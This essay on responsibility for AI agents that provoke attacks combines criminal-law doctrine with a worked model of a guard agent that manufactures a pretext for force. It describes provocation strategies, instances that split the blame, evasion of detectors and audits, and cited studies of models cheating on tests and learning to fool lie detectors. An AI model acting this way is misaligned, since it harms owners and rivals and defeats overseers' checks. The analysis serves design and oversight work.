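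The conclusion doesn't follow if people can lose a right that others keep. A tenant who has signed away his right to complain about noise can't complain, but his neighbors still can. *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* (Ferzan, 2016) describes an aggressor's forfeiture as similarly personal, since aggressors lose their protection only against people who know that they must use defensive force. A provoker's loss could be personal too, so that Ray might lose the right to hit Tom while Ray's friend keeps the right to pull Tom off him. That would also answer Robinson's complaint about two people who do the same thing side by side, at least in fights.

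Forfeiture would create a loophole, however. If Ray's friend knows nothing about the plan and breaks Tom's jaw to protect Ray, the friend is justified and Ray hasn't hit anyone. Robinson noticed that existing law had no obvious way to hold the provoker liable for a rescuer's act, though he thought a rule about causing innocent people to commit crimes might work. His own statute covers such cases expressly by applying whether the provoker or somebody else performs the justified act. A designer who adopts forfeiture would need a similar clause.

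The guard is also protecting its owner, whose servers are at risk and who may know nothing about the provocation. That makes the guard more like Iago than Ray, because an innocent party will suffer if it does nothing. Even on Ferzan's account, the guard should therefore stop the attack, and its designers should penalize its decision to take the slot. If the owner knew about the provocation and hoped to profit from it, the owner would be in Ray's position and would have a much weaker claim to the guard's protection.

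## Earlier selves, copies and allies

Ray is clear-headed when he hits Tom. Whatever right he lost by telling the joke, he can still choose at t2 whether to throw the punch. *Actio libera in causa* originally concerned people whose own actions at t1 had left them unable to choose at t2.

Hruschka (2003), in *La imputación ordinaria y extraordinaria en Pufendorf*, traces the idea to a 1660 treatise by the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf. Pufendorf distinguished acts that are free in themselves from acts that are free only in their cause.

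In *Actio libera in causa and Intoxication*, Dimock separates two rules that now share the Latin name. One waives the usual requirement that a criminal act be voluntary. The other is forfeiture, and only this rule could apply to Ray, because his punch is voluntary. Dimock suggests that Pufendorf and his successors had only the first rule in mind.

### A drug taken in order to kill

Finkelstein and Katz discuss a man who swallows a pill he knows will make him insane and violent. He takes it in front of the person he wants dead, hoping it will make him kill. It does, and he pleads temporary insanity. German theorists have two main ways to convict him.

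On the *elements model*, another name for the prepositioning theory, his crime is swallowing the pill, and from then on his body is like a bullet in flight. He swallowed the pill freely, he wanted the victim to die, and the pill led to the death.

On the *exception model*, which Hruschka revived, the killer's crime is the killing itself. Insanity would normally excuse it, but he can't use that excuse because he broke his secondary duty not to put himself in a state where he might kill.

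The two models give different results if nobody dies. Suppose the pill takes effect and the man wanders off. On the elements model, he had already done everything needed for murder when he swallowed the pill, so he is guilty of attempted murder. He is still guilty even if he decides, while drugged, to spare the victim. Finkelstein and Katz find it peculiar to call getting drunk attempted murder, and the same objection applies to the pill. On the exception model, he is guilty of nothing, because a breach of the secondary duty matters only if it leads to harm.

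Causation is also a problem for the elements model. Drunk or drugged people can often still control their movements, and a later voluntary act may break the chain of causation between the pill and the death.

Finkelstein and Katz think the exception model may be the most promising, but Hruschka doesn't explain where the exception stops. For example, a man who buys a painting because he hates it and then destroys it has also arranged to have a defense, but nobody would convict him of destroying someone else's property.

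### The man who slept armed

One February evening, a man named Fain and a friend fell asleep in the public room of a hotel in Nicholasville, Kentucky. The friend soon woke, paid for a bed and asked the porter, Henry Smith, to wake Fain. Smith shook him harder and harder, and at one point said he believed Fain was dead. Fain finally looked up and told Smith to leave him alone. When Smith kept hold of his coat, Fain drew a pistol, fired three times and killed him. Fain said afterwards that he had shot someone but didn't know who.

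The trial judge refused to let the jury hear that Fain had walked in his sleep since infancy, that he often became violent when people woke him, or that he had lost sleep because his children were ill. The jury convicted him of manslaughter, and he received a two-year sentence.

In *Fain v. Commonwealth* (1879), Kentucky's highest court ordered a new trial. Judge Cofer wrote that Fain had committed no crime if he was unconscious when he fired, and that he had acted in self-defense if he was half awake and honestly thought Smith was trying to kill him, even without reasonable grounds for that belief.

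Judge Cofer assumed that Fain "no doubt" knew about his condition, although nobody had proved it. If he did, going to sleep in a public room with a pistol was "a grave breach of social duty" that deserved some punishment. But the judge knew of no law that punished it. Sleeping with a weapon had injured nobody, and the law punished only acts by people who were responsible at the time.

Either German model would connect the two moments. On the elements model, Fain recklessly killed Smith by going to sleep armed. New York's highest court reached a similar result in 1956. It held that a driver who had a seizure and killed four girls could be criminally responsible, because he knew he was prone to seizures. On the exception model, Fain would lose the plea of unconsciousness, and a court might treat him as if he had been awake. That seems too harsh, because a man who was awake and shot a porter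 for shaking him could be guilty of murder.

### Intending to lose control

Fain meant to fall asleep, but that doesn't show he meant to shoot anyone. Even people who have a crime in mind may intend less than they seem to. Finkelstein and Katz describe someone who drinks to work up the courage to kill. Before the first glass, he intends only to acquire an intention to kill, and they doubt that this is enough for murder.

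Dimock compares several people who lose control through their own earlier acts. Shakira has a hypnotist implant a command that will make her poison her husband a week later. Sandhu forgets to take his epilepsy medication and drives. Shakira intends a death, while Sandhu is at most negligent. Dimock would match their liability to what each intended or foresaw beforehand, and would allow a defense if the result was entirely unforeseen.

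For years, Canadian law ignored these differences. Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, describes a rule Parliament passed after the Supreme Court allowed a defense of extreme intoxication in a sexual assault case. The rule let the intention to become intoxicated stand in for the intention to commit the offense. Tiffany objects that the same principle would cover a woman who drank three cups of vodka punch, unaware that someone had added a date-rape drug, and then tried to drive home. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2022, and Parliament replaced it with one that applies only if the danger was objectively foreseeable.

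Tiffany rejects the new version too, because it still moves a guilty state of mind from one time to another. Tiffany would instead make it an offense to become dangerously intoxicated and treat any assault that follows as a consequence of that offense. This approach seems better, and a similar offense of sleeping armed would have solved Judge Cofer's problem.

Husak thinks we can judge intoxicated offenders at the time of the offence (t2) alone, by how little concern for other people their conduct shows. Dimock replies that only voluntary conduct can show this. A sleepwalker's movements don't show how much he cares about others unless we also consider what he knew before he fell asleep.

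Some people stay in control but make it harder for themselves to obey the law later. Johnson (2021), in *When Provocation Is No Excuse*, calls a risk *self-mediated* if it depends on a person's own future choices. In 2018, Michael Drejka was arguing with a woman about where she had parked at a Florida store when her boyfriend, Markeis McGlockton, shoved him to the ground. Drejka shot McGlockton, who was backing away. A court convicted him only of manslaughter because he had acted in the heat of passion. But after an earlier confrontation with another man at the same store, Drejka had said he would have shot him if he'd had a gun.

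Johnson would convict people like Drejka of murder. Most people avoid killing in anger partly by not carrying a loaded gun, and if the law excuses someone who takes that risk, other people bear the consequences. Johnson's position goes further than Robinson's rule on contrived defenses, since Drejka's gun caused neither the shove nor his anger. Johnson reaches murder by adding the fault of carrying the gun to the fault of firing it. That is debatable, because a reckless decision to carry a gun in the morning doesn't make a later killing any more deliberate.

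### A response that fires by itself

A guard agent would be like the pill-taker if it installed a program that disables the rival whenever the rival attacks. Once the program is running, the guard has no decision to make at t2. If the guard then takes the contested slot, provocation is still worth 47, but an investigator who looked only for decisions the guard made during the attack would find none.

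Installing the program isn't wrong in itself. The defensive exception lets the guard disable an attacker, and it shouldn't matter whether the guard does so directly or through a program it set up earlier.

Finkelstein and Katz discuss a similar question about spring guns, which fire automatically at intruders. They describe Alexander's argument that owners may protect property with a spring gun if potential thieves know about it, since owners may also keep their property on a dangerous mountaintop. Finkelstein and Katz suspect a flaw in the larger argument, whose conclusion is that people may shoot thieves by hand.

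The condition about warning still helps show why a guard installed its program. A guard that wants to prevent attacks should tell the rival about the program, because the warning may deter an attack. A guard that profits from attacks has a reason to keep quiet. Silence doesn't prove a bad motive, but investigators should be able to find out what the rival knew.

A badly tuned program is closer to Fain's case. Suppose a network handles 200 maintenance connections a month, and the program mistakes one in 100 for an attack. It would disable about two harmless programs a month, although nobody intended that. The fault lies in installing the program without testing it or despite the test results. A designer can penalize that step even before anything goes wrong, much as Tiffany would penalize dangerous intoxication.

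The guard may also be responsible for its lack of milder options. In the example so far, only permanent force would stop the rival. If the guard could have installed a tool to block attacks and chose not to, it is like Trish in one of Johnson's examples, who goes four-wheeling in a blizzard and has to break into a stranger's cabin to avoid freezing to death. Breaking in is the right choice by then, but in most states she would lose the necessity defense if she was at fault for being in that situation.

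### An instance that doesn't remember

Several *instances*, or separate running copies, of the same AI model can work on one network without sharing a memory. Suppose instance A takes the contested slot, finishes its job and shuts down. Instance B then starts up with no record of the slot, finds the rival attacking and disables it.

Unlike the pill-taker, B fully controls what it does and lacks only information. A closer comparison is *perpetration by means*, in which one person commits a crime by using an innocent person as a tool. Some theorists also apply this idea to contrived defenses, treating the earlier self as an accomplice of the later one.

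Finkelstein and Katz object that cooperating with yourself isn't the same as cooperating with someone else. Paying a killer can already count as attempted murder, while spending the same money on a weapon for yourself may count only as preparation.

Splitting one person into two can also make a provoker look less guilty. In an example from *Entrapment Through the Lens of the Actio Libera in Causa*, one person sends another to a place where the sender expects him to get into a scuffle with a third person, who dies in it. It is far from clear that we would hold the sender liable, but our reaction changes if the sender and the fighter are the same person.

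If each instance is credited only with its own losses and gains, the total value of 47 from provocation splits into −1 for A, which takes the slot, and 48 for B, which deals with the attack (0.60 × 80). If A stays neutral, A gets 0 and B gets 4. An instance whose objective includes only its own score therefore has no reason to provoke. A has a reason only if its objective includes B's gains, and it may learn to provoke if its training rewarded both instances together. B does not need to remember anything in either case.

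An experimenter can detect this with the option-removal test by taking away B's permission to use force and checking whether A still takes the slot. In a test of B alone, B would look like a guard that only responds to attacks.

### An ally who sees only the attack

If A and B really are separate agents, B may have a good defense. Under Washington's pattern jury instruction *WPIC 16.04.01 Aggressor—Defense of Others*, people may use necessary force to protect someone they reasonably believe to be innocent and in danger, even if the person they protect is in fact the aggressor.

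Suppose Ray throws the first punch at Tom while Ray's friend is in the restroom. The friend comes back, sees Tom hitting Ray and knocks Tom down. If that was the only way to protect Ray, the friend is justified, even though Tom was lawfully defending himself. If the friend had seen Ray's punch or helped to plan the fight, he could hardly believe that Ray was innocent.

The instruction doesn't protect Ray himself. An optional phrase in its companion, Washington Pattern Jury Instructions' *WPIC 16.04 Aggressor—Defense of Self*, also bars aggressors from claiming defense of another person. If that phrase applied to the guard, the guard could not provoke an attack on its owner's servers and then claim to be defending the owner. This is harsher than Ferzan's view that someone who endangers an innocent party has a duty to protect them.

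Whether B's belief is reasonable depends on what B could have checked. Ray's friend can't review the bar's security footage before he steps in, but B might be able to read a shared log in milliseconds. If the log records that A broke into the rival's system a second earlier, B has no excuse for ignoring it. If the log records only that A took an open slot, B would probably see nothing unusual, and its belief would be reasonable.

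B's innocence makes it harder to hold A responsible as an accomplice. Finkelstein and Katz note that accomplices usually share the justification of the person they help, so B's good defense might protect A too. They suggest an exception for an accomplice who maliciously exposed the other person to the danger. That exception would cover A if it wanted the attack, but probably not if it was merely careless.

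### When several agents count as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose that a group counts as a collective agent if we can predict its behavior by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. The members don't need a leader or even the same objectives.

One definition of when a group counts as a single agent compares two causal models. The detailed model includes each member's decisions and goals, while the simpler one replaces the members with a single decision-maker. The group counts as one agent if the simpler model faithfully represents the detailed one, including how behavior changes when someone intervenes.

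Anything can pass the test as an agent whose goal is equally satisfied by every outcome. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues define a *non-trivial* agent as one that behaves differently in at least two settings.

An experimenter could apply this to A and B by varying the value of disabling the rival. For a single guard, provocation is worthwhile when that value is 22 but not when it is 21. Suppose A receives none of this value but still stops taking the slot when the value falls below about the same threshold. Treating A and B as one agent would then predict A's behavior, but treating A as an agent that considers only its own score would not. If A takes the slot equally often at every value, it is probably doing ordinary work.

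A group can also pursue a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of actor-critic programs. The actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither is trying to maximize the real reward, but together they can behave as if they were. Similarly, A might take slots because another program rates that highly, while B has learned only to stop attacks. An investigator who looked for an intentional provoker would find neither A nor B guilty, even if the group reliably provoked attacks and benefited from them.

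This test helps with prediction but doesn't settle who is to blame. Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets as groups we might see as collective agents, but we wouldn't hold every trader responsible for everything a market does.

### The instance, the system and the developer

Responsibility for a manufactured threat could rest with the instance that provoked the attack, the system it belongs to, or the people who built that system.

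If something specific to one instance's run, such as an unusual instruction, led it to provoke an attack, investigators should examine that instance. To find out whether this happened, they need an identifier for each instance, a record of its instructions and what it could observe, and a timeline that connects its actions to the attack and the response. Shutting down only that instance achieves little if other copies would do the same.

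When they would, the fault lies in the system, meaning the model together with its objectives, permissions and the other agents it works with. One incident is rarely enough to show this. Investigators need to know which model version and permissions each instance had, how the system divided rewards, and what happened in tests when one agent's permission changed. The remedy is to retrain the model or change how the agents work together.

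In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo argues that criminal responsibility has to rest with people because an AI system can't supply the conduct and mental state that a crime requires. Bo discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. American safety investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber, but prosecutors charged only the driver. Bo sees this as typical of a tendency to blame users and overlook developers.

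Bo's basic conditions for connecting programmers to a harm are that they could understand and foresee the risk, and that it fell within their "functional obligations". Developers who saw that slot-taking earned far more reward in training could foresee that the guard would learn to take slots. To foresee the harm, they would also need to know that slot-taking led to attacks. Bo thinks programmers arguably can't foresee errors caused by mislabeled training data, so the records should show who prepared the data, who chose the rewards, who saw the test results and who approved the release.

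If a company has no record linking instance B's response to instance A taking the slot, investigators can't tell whether the two acted independently, and the company could benefit from its own poor records. At least in its internal reviews, the company should treat them as one agent until tests show otherwise.

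## Comparing rules for an AI guard

A company must decide what a guard should lose by provoking an attack, however it divides the blame among instances. Without any rule, the original guard gets 4 from staying neutral and 47 from provoking an attack. The table shows how four rules change those values.

| Rule | Neutrality | Provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture: a guard caught provoking loses its defense | 4 − 6.5f | 47 − 78d |
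| Penalty: a guard caught provoking keeps its defense but later loses F | 4 | 47 − dF |
| Baseline scoring: the score ignores any change the guard makes to the chance of attack | 4 | 3 |
| Gain limit: force may stop an attack but brings no lasting gain | −1 | −13 |

Here d is the share of provocations that a detector catches, and f is the share of innocent guards that it wrongly blames.

### Forfeiture

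An attack is worth 80 to a guard that may respond and −50 to one that may not. Provocation is therefore worth

0.60 × [80(1 − d) − 50d] − 1 = 47 − 78d

An innocent guard that the detector wrongly blames suffers the same loss, so neutrality is worth 0.05 × (80 − 130f) = 4 − 6.5f. If the detector never blames an innocent guard (f = 0), it has to catch more than 43/78 of provocations, or about 55%. False blame makes neutrality less attractive, which raises the threshold slightly, to about 57% at f = 0.2.

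False blame matters more to the owner, whose servers take 30 more units of damage from each attack that the guard can't answer. A rival could also learn which events make a guard look like a provoker, cause those events and then attack.

The detector also has to decide within milliseconds, before the guard responds. Retraining a copy of the guard or offering it another machine can reveal why it took the slot, but both take too long. The detector can check little more than who took the slot and when, so forfeiture relies on the weakest evidence, and nobody can correct a mistake until after the attack.

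### A penalty for the earlier act

Reviewers can delay a penalty until they have better evidence. If the guard keeps its defense but loses F whenever reviewers find that it provoked the rival, it no longer gains from provocation once dF exceeds 43, where d is the share of provocations they catch. Reviewers who catch only 30% would be too unreliable for forfeiture, but they can deter the guard if F is above about 143. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) states more generally that the probability of monitoring needed to deter an agent is the benefit of the offense divided by the penalty.

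This rule protects the owner's servers but not the rival. If the penalty is too small, the guard will disable the rival and accept the loss.

False blame can make the rule very harsh. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of provocations and wrongly blame 10% of neutral guards. F must then exceed 43/(0.3 − 0.1) = 215, and a neutral guard expects to lose 21.5 per episode, far more than the 4 it gains. The guard might avoid useful work that reviewers could mistake for provocation.

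The company can avoid most of this by imposing the penalty only if the rival actually attacks, much as Robinson's draft statute requires that someone perform the prohibited act. The expected penalty is then 0.60 × 0.3F = 0.18F for a provoker and 0.05 × 0.1F = 0.005F for a neutral guard. F must rise to about 246, but the neutral guard's expected loss falls to about 1.2.

Setting a huge penalty and auditing very rarely can fail if the company decides from week to week whether audits are worth the money. Suppose an audit costs 2 and catching a provocation is worth 40 to the company. The company will audit only if it expects provocation in more than one episode in 20. When guards provoke less often than that, the audits stop and guards benefit from provocation again. The provocation rate therefore settles at about 5% whatever the penalty F is, and a larger F only makes audits less frequent. *AI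 Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this effect, known as the "paradox of penalties", in a model of an AI and its auditor.

The remedy is to commit to an audit rate in advance. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, larger penalties reduce offenses only if the inspector is committed to gathering information. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites a result by Rahman that occasional, deliberately induced violations can keep an inspector honest. A company could similarly plant staged provocations in its logs and count how many its reviewers find, which would also give an estimate of d.

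### Why a fine may not change a trained guard

A person can change their behavior the day after hearing about a new fine, but a trained guard may go on doing whatever earned the most reward in training. In 100 training episodes, taking the slot earned 4,700 and leaving it alone earned 400. Charging the guard's account after deployment doesn't change those rewards. But if training includes a penalty of 150 for each provocation caught, and reviewers catch 30% of them, taking the slot earns only 4,700 − 30 × 150 = 200. That is less than the 400 for leaving it alone, so training favors neutrality.

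According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), incentive schemes such as performance pay rely on human self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and building self-interest into an agent might be counterproductive. For example, a guard that cared about its own money or survival would have a new reason to hide evidence from reviewers.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that legal penalties can influence an agent that never encountered them in training, as long as the agent learns about them and they affect its goals. That is plausible for a guard built on a language model that reads its instructions and plans ahead. Such penalties wouldn't influence a guard that learned to take slots by trial and error and cannot learn about fines.

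Even for language models, the evidence that incentives affect behavior is mixed. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) sets three conditions for a real incentive: the agent can observe it, it depends on verified results, and it enters the agent's options or payoff. In 240 runs on 60 tasks, merely describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Allocating resources differently raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, which shows that better resources help but doesn't show that they motivated the agents.

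Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether the threat of being caught reduces cheating. They gave models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. Some episodes included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of episodes without the notice and 75% with it, while Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 episodes without it and 26 of 60 with it. The notice barely changed how often DeepSeek and Qwen cheated. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time, and two Claude models never cheated. These comparisons between models were exploratory, and the planned test across five models didn't show a statistically significant effect after correction.

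The models' answers to hypothetical dilemmas poorly predicted their behavior. GPT-5.6 rejected the shortcut in all 200 dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes. Plain guidance worked much better than the threat of an audit. When Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification took priority and that they could leave the bad test failing, none cheated in 280 episodes. Without that guidance, many agents had probably been resolving conflicting instructions in the wrong way. A guard's instructions should likewise say that it is allowed to lose a slot, or even a competition with the rival, rather than provoke an attack.

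Telling an agent the size of a fine can make it less likely to comply. In Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, 12 models acted as purchasing assistants under a rule that required environmentally certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the rule was stated plainly without a fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% with a likely audit and a fine of $7,200. Five of the 12 models complied every time with or without the small fine, and each condition had at most 25 trials. Still, a guard that reads about a penalty of 100 and a 30% detection rate could work out that provocation carries an expected penalty of 30 and gains it 43.

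If training includes the penalty, the guard may learn which provocations reviewers miss. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied this problem with lies. Its reward scheme assigned 2 to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie that it caught. At a fixed detection rate, telling the truth earns more reward on average once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a model can also learn to tell lies that are harder to detect. With a training method that let models explore, some learned to evade the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when training kept the model close to its original behavior.

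The detection rate d may therefore fall during the guard's training. A company that measured it at 30% at the start should measure it again at the end, using provocations that the trained guard favors.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists sanctions for AI agents that include disabling them, confiscating their assets and modifying them. Disabling or modifying an agent can work even if it doesn't care about being punished. As the alternative to sanctions, the paper discusses an agent with what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called an "internal point of view". Such an agent treats the law as a standard for its own conduct and complies even without sanctions.

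### Scoring against a baseline

A designer can also stop rewarding the guard for making an attack more likely. When scoring the guard's choice at t1, the designer treats the chance of attack as 0.05 whatever the guard did. Provocation then scores 0.05 × 80 − 1 = 3, and neutrality scores 0.05 × 80 = 4. Nobody has to detect the provocation, because taking the slot only lowers the guard's score by 1.

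*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes this method. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with arrows from the agent's decision to the things it affects and from those things to the agent's reward. The agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that thing to its reward. For the guard, one path runs from taking the slot to the cost of 1, and another runs from taking the slot through the rival's attack to the payoff of 80.

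The designer then marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that a good reward for it is hard to specify and manipulating it can easily do harm. A *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action. The score therefore leaves out any effect the action has by way of the attack. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent trained this way no longer intends to affect the delicate part.

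In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can clear it only by pushing the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets 10. An agent whose score assumes that the person stays put takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short path, because its next decision starts from the new situation. Similarly, a guard scored this way would respond to an attack that had already begun, because responding would still be worth 80 and holding back −50.

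Earlier *indifference methods* also aimed to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot gives everyone a wristband, which makes its later sales look permissible. Its expected reward is 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

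Their first solution is to reward sales according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot's conduct can't change this, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The default policy can provide a sound baseline without being a good policy. In this example, checking every ID would lose the robot money. Another of their methods makes an agent act as if an event will never happen. That would be a bad choice for the guard, because the guard would stop preparing for attacks.

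The guard's baseline doesn't have to be accurate, but the guard must not be able to influence it. If the designer assumes a chance of attack p, neutrality scores 80p and provocation scores 80p − 1, so neutrality is better by 1 for any p. But suppose the designer keeps updating the baseline from recent logs, and one provocation raises it by 0.001 for the next 100 episodes. That provocation adds 0.001 × 80 × 100 = 8 to later scores, well above the 1 it subtracts. And if the designer measures the baseline after the guard has taken the slot, the baseline is 0.60 and provocation is worth 47 again. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found a similar problem with off switches. An agent compensated for what it would expect after reaching the button could still have a reason to avoid the button.

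Farquhar and colleagues prefer a baseline from a trusted default policy, run in simulation. People may disagree about which policy to choose. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) faces the same issue because it defines harm as causing an outcome worse than a default. In one of its examples, a patient dies because an AI system missed a tumor. The family compares the outcome with what a human doctor would probably have found, while the hospital compares it with what the system's overall policy could have achieved. Estimating the effects is also difficult. Farquhar and colleagues note that when effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone generally can't separate the causal paths.

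The main flaw of baseline scoring is that the guard ignores attacks it causes. The backup guard, which gains 60 from running its backup, scores 63 whether it uses the contested slot or the other machine. It therefore has no reason to prefer the other machine, although using the slot leads to 55 more attacks per 100 episodes. This leaves both the owner and the rival exposed to careless provocation.

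Farquhar and colleagues recognize this limit. Their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, so that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. They tested it on a simulated article recommender that could do better by making its users' tastes more predictable. Removing that incentive slowed the change in users' tastes but didn't stop it, since even random recommendations changed them a little. A rival that attacks over a lost processor slot is also unstable in this sense.

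Designers can reduce the problem by weighting gains from an attack by its baseline probability and losses by its real probability. The contested slot is then worth 60 − 1 + 0.05 × 100 − 0.60 × 20 = 52 to the backup guard, while the other machine is still worth 63. This allows some bullying, since a rival that credibly threatened a 60% chance of attack could stop any task worth less than 11, compared with 34 under forfeiture.

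More recent proposals handle the unwanted incentive in different ways:

- *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to consider only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. It proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. A MONA guard would see the cost of taking the slot but not the later gain, though it might still provoke the rival if the overseer mistakenly approved.
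- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several aims, one of which is to leave the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. A similar aim for the guard, placed above its ordinary work, would be to leave the chance of attack unchanged. That would send the backup guard to the other machine, but it would also let a rival stop any task by threatening to attack over it.
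- *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an agent's goal so that the agent neither causes nor prevents a shutdown, and can be applied to any goal.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. That reasoning doesn't carry over to the guard, because provoking an attack gives it permission to use force, whereas a shutdown request gives people a chance to stop the agent.

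### Limiting the gain

An outside scheduler can keep a guard from gaining after it withdraws from a fight, and the gain limit extends this restriction to every attack. Alternatively, a second guard with no stake in the result can handle the attack. With no gain to offset the damage of 20, provocation is again worth −13, and neutrality is worth 0.05 × (−20) = −1. The backup guard also behaves well, since it gets 58 from the other machine and only 47 from the contested slot, where the extra attacks now harm it and bring it no gain.

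Under this rule, nobody has to detect provocation or prove intent, but someone has to list every way the guard could benefit. An unlisted gain of about 22 is enough to make provocation worthwhile for the guard again. For example, the guard might earn a bonus for each intruder it stops, or its remaining work might run faster.

A guard can also gain from a permanent end to attacks, as the network defender Blue could. A neutral guard loses an average of 1 per episode to the rival's attacks. If disabling the rival ends those attacks for good, a guard that expects to work for more than about 22 further episodes can gain overall by provoking an attack. The network's owner could prevent this by starting a clean copy of the rival after each incident. That would also protect the rival's owner, who otherwise loses the program permanently whenever the guard disables it.

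If a second guard arrives too late, the attack does 50 damage instead of 20, so a designer may let the first guard act when no other guard is available. But if the first guard can then keep the gain, it can wait until the second is busy, provoke the rival and get the full 47. The gain limit should apply in those emergencies too. The two guards also shouldn't share a reward, or the first could provoke attacks for the second to profit from.

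### A combined rule

These rules fail in different circumstances, so combining them makes sense. In the pseudocode below, [J] marks each line that needs human judgment.

```
BEFORE ACTING
  b = chance of attack after the neutral action              [J1]
  for each available action a:
      p = chance of attack after a, estimated from tests
      score(a) = ordinary benefit of a - cost of a
               + b * listed gains from an attack             [J2]
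               - p * (damage to owner + w * harm to rival)   [J3]
  choose the action with the highest score

DURING AN ATTACK
  if the attack is real and unlawful:                        [J4]
      use the least harmful response that will stop it       [J5]
      outside scheduler withholds all listed gains           [J2]

AFTER AN ATTACK
  if p - b is above the review limit                         [J6]
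     and reviewers find no good reason for a:                [J7]
      subtract F from the guard's training score
```

The rule includes the penalty, baseline scoring and the gain limit. It excludes forfeiture because that would leave the owner's servers undefended if the guard were wrongly blamed.

Suppose first that w is 0, so harm to the rival does not affect the score, and that the scheduler withholds every gain. The listed gains are then 0, and the scores are as follows.

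| Action | Original guard | Backup guard |
|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | −1 | −1 |
| Take the contested slot | −13 | 47 |
| Use the other machine | Not applicable | 58 |

The original guard stays neutral, and the backup guard uses the other machine. If the scheduler fails and the guard receives the whole gain of 100, the rule credits it with only 0.05 × 100 = 5. Every score rises by that same amount, so the choices don't change.

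The rule can still fail if a gain is missing from the list. If the designer measures "ordinary benefit" by the number of jobs the guard completes over the next month, the score includes the gain of 100 at the real chance of attack, because the guard will complete more jobs once the rival is gone. Taking the slot is then worth 47 to the original guard again. Baseline scoring and the gain limit both fail here because they depend on the same list. Only the penalty is left, and it must be about 246 if reviewers catch 30% of provocations and wrongly blame 10% of neutral guards.

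People have to decide what counts as neutral (J1), which gains to list (J2), and which attacks are unlawful (J4). They also have to decide when a response is too harmful even if nothing milder would work (J5), and how much extra risk should trigger a review (J6).

For J7, reviewers could use the conditions for responsibility in Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), *Responsibility of AI Systems*. These cover what the agent knew, what it was trying to do, which norms applied, whether its action caused the outcome, and whether it had a reasonable opportunity to act differently. *Responsibility of AI Systems* adds that ignorance may not excuse an agent that could have obtained the information, which supports judging the guard by what its logs show. If the backup guard could have used the other machine, it also had a reasonable alternative to the slot.

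The weight w on harm to the rival (J3) makes no difference while the other machine is available, because a larger w makes the contested slot even less attractive. It matters when there is nowhere else to run the backup. If being disabled costs the rival 100, taking the slot is worth 47 − 60w and staying neutral is worth −1 − 5w, so the guard should take the slot if w is below about 0.87 and otherwise stay neutral. A low weight means the guard will often disable the rival over a backup, but raising it rewards bullying.
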